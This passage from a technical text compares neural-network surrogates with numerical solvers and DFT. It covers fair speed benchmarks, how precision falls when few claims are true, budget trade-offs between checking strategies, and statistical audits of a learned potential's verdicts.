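McGreivy and Hakim propose two rules for comparing a neural network fairly with a numerical solver. The two must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver must be efficient for that problem. They point out that without the first rule, one could conclude that a solver is orders of magnitude faster than itself. A common mistake was to time the network against the very accurate solver run that had produced its training data. On a coarser grid, the solver would have been faster and might still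 have matched the network's accuracy.

They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the numerical method then beat the network.

Later studies that follow these rules report smaller gains. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) reduced the solver's resolution until its accuracy matched the network's, and found speed-ups of about 2 for a heat equation and 4 for an equation describing a quantity carried by a flow. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, ignored training time, which favours the network. At low to moderate accuracy, their networks were about ten times as fast as good numerical solvers for Darcy flow and a two-dimensional fluid. For Darcy flow, though, the network's error levelled off near 0.5% despite more data and larger models, while a finer grid could bring the solver's error below that.

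The speed gains are larger where the solver is slow. Huang and Stuart also used a network to predict the air pressure on the surface of cars, with average errors of 12 to 13.5%. A run of the flow solver OpenFOAM with a similar error took about 31 minutes on 256 processor cores. The two errors are measured against different reference solutions, so the match is only approximate. The network predicts only the surface pressure, whereas the solver computes the whole flow.

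Some papers still report very large speed-ups. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) reports three to nearly four orders of magnitude, but it timed the numerical solver on a single processor core. A reader should check the accuracy and hardware of both the surrogate and the solver before using such a figure to plan a budget.

### When fewer of the claims are true

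Speed lets a project check more claims, and the extra claims are often less likely to be true. The leading potential on Matbench Discovery has a precision of 0.931 and a recall of 0.939 on a test set in which about 15.3% of the crystals are stable. Given 10,000 crystals with the same share of stable ones, it would accept about 1,543 as stable. About 106 of those would be unstable, and it would miss about 93 stable ones.

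Precision depends on the mix of claims as well as on the oracle. Let π be the share of claims that are true, r the recall, and f the share of false claims that the oracle accepts. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In the example, f is 106 out of 8,470, or about 1.26%. The table keeps r and f fixed and changes only the share of true claims.

| Share of claims that are true | True claims accepted, of 10,000 checked | False claims accepted | Precision |
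|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3% | 1,437 | 106 | 93% |
| 5% | 470 | 119 | 80% |
| 1% | 94 | 124 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 126 | 7% |

When only 1% of the claims are true, most of the claims the oracle accepts are false, even though the oracle is as good as before. Such low shares are realistic. The search through 39 billion candidate arrangements described earlier reported about one near-stable structure per 85,000 candidates.

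The error rates may also change. The value of f is an average over the false claims in the test set, so it depends on how far those claims lie from the threshold. Under the normal-error assumption used earlier, a potential with this accuracy accepts about 1% of crystals that are 50 meV per atom above the hull, but 14% of those 23.5 meV above it. Suppose that 1% of a generator's crystals are stable and the rest are split equally between those two distances. Then f rises to about 7.5%, and only about 11% of the accepted crystals are stable.

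A generator that mostly proposed absurd crystals would have the opposite effect, because such crystals lie far above the hull and are easy for the potential to reject. Recall can also change, and would probably fall if the stable crystals lay only just below the hull or contained unfamiliar chemistry.

### One budget spent in two ways

In the earlier example, the same budget covers either a surrogate check of 10,000 claims or a DFT check of 100 random ones. This hundredfold difference in speed is within the range that Li and colleagues measured. The example counted only the false claims caught, but a full comparison also counts the true claims lost. If we assume for now that DFT's verdicts are correct, the DFT check makes no errors on its 100 claims, but it leaves 9,900 without a verdict, and the project has to set them aside or accept them unchecked.

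| Strategy | False claims accepted (15.3% true) | True claims lost (15.3% true) | False claims accepted (1% true) | True claims lost (1% true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate checks all 10,000 | 106 | 93 | 124 | 6 |
| DFT checks 100, project sets the rest aside | 0 | 1,515 | 0 | 99 |
| DFT checks 100, project accepts the rest | 8,385 | 0 | 9,801 | 0 |

Let A be the harm from accepting a false claim and R the harm from losing a true one. When 15.3% of the claims are true, the surrogate does less harm than setting the unchecked claims aside if

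106A + 93R < 1,515R

which means that A must be less than about 13 times R. When only 1% are true, A must be less than about 0.75 times R.

A false accept does little harm if it only adds a candidate to a list for further calculation, but much more if a laboratory spends months trying to make the compound. If Riebesell and colleagues are right that a false lead usually does more harm than a missed material, then A is larger than R. In that case, with 1% of claims true, acting on the surrogate's verdicts alone would do more harm than setting the unchecked claims aside.

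The third strategy is usual when most claims are true. Published crystal structures, for instance, stay in the database unless someone finds a fault. A false rejection then does little harm if a person inspects the structure before changing anything, as Hušák and colleagues did with the worst cases in their survey. These conditions favour checking every claim with the surrogate.

The two strategies also leave different kinds of error. The surrogate's false accepts may cluster in one chemical family, because a potential tends to repeat its mistakes on similar compounds. The claims that a random DFT check misses have no such pattern. Both strategies retain DFT's modelling error.

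For a claim about a whole set, simulating a small random sample is better than using a surrogate. If DFT finds 15 stable crystals in a random sample of 100 from a set of 10,000, the share in the whole set is probably between 9% and 23%, which is enough to reject the claim that most of them are stable.

A project can also use the two oracles in stages. *Perfumer* (2026) relaxed 553 structures with a learned potential before DFT, which cut the total time from 277.8 hours to 101.1.

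### Auditing a surrogate with a simulator

A project that relies on a surrogate can run the simulator on a random sample of its verdicts to estimate how often they are right. In the crystal-generator study by Prakash and colleagues, DFT agreed with the learned potential's verdict on 63 of 67 structures, or 94%. With so few checks, the long-run rate could be noticeably higher or lower. If a share p of n checks agree, a standard 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

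[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 63 out of 67, this gives a range of about 86 to 98%. It would take roughly 540 checks to narrow the margin to about two percentage points on either side.

The interval applies only to claims drawn in the same way as the sample, so it doesn't cover crystals on sparse hulls, the output of another generator or a longer search. The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. Structures from the same training run may resemble one another, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

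An agreement rate can also overstate how reliable a surrogate's acceptances are. All four disagreements among the 67 structures were false accepts, and the potential had rejected at least one structure, so its error rate among the structures it accepted was higher than 4 in 67. To estimate how many accepted claims are false, an auditor should sample only accepted claims.

If a random sample of n accepted claims contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of accepted claims are false therefore takes about 300 checks with no errors. In the *Perfumer* test, relaxation with DFT alone averaged half an hour per structure, so 300 checks would take about 150 hours.

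False rejects are much harder to audit when true claims are rare. In the example where 1% of claims are true, the surrogate rejects about 9,780 claims, of which only 6 are true. A random audit of 100 rejections would have a 94% chance of finding none of those 6, so finding none would be almost no help in estimating how many true claims the surrogate had rejected.

### Matching the oracle to the claim

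The table matches kinds of claim to the more suitable oracle.

| Claim | More suitable oracle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many ordinary crystals, some of which lie on the DFT hull | Learned potential | Precision of 0.931 and recall of 0.939 on Matbench Discovery |
| One crystal lies a few meV per atom below the DFT hull | DFT | The leading potential's average error of 17 meV per atom can reverse the verdict |
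| No other packing of a drug molecule is more stable | Learned potential | CSP-MACE-Å nearly matched DFT on 28 compounds and can search far more packings |
| A charged defect has a particular structure | DFT from independent starting structures | For the antimony vacancy in Sb₂Se₃, potentials matched DFT in 2 of 20 cases |
| A seepage calculation is accurate to 0.1% | Numerical solver on successively finer grids | Huang and Stuart's networks levelled off near 0.5% |
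| A local heat record will fall next week | AI weather ensemble | AI ensembles did better against both reanalysis and weather stations |
| A cyclone will become stronger than any in the training data | Physics-based model, with a correction for its coarse grid | FourCastNet, trained without strong storms, never predicted Category 5 for Hurricane Lee |
| A predicted compound will form as an ordered crystal | Laboratory synthesis | Standard DFT checks and potentials trained on DFT both assume perfect order |
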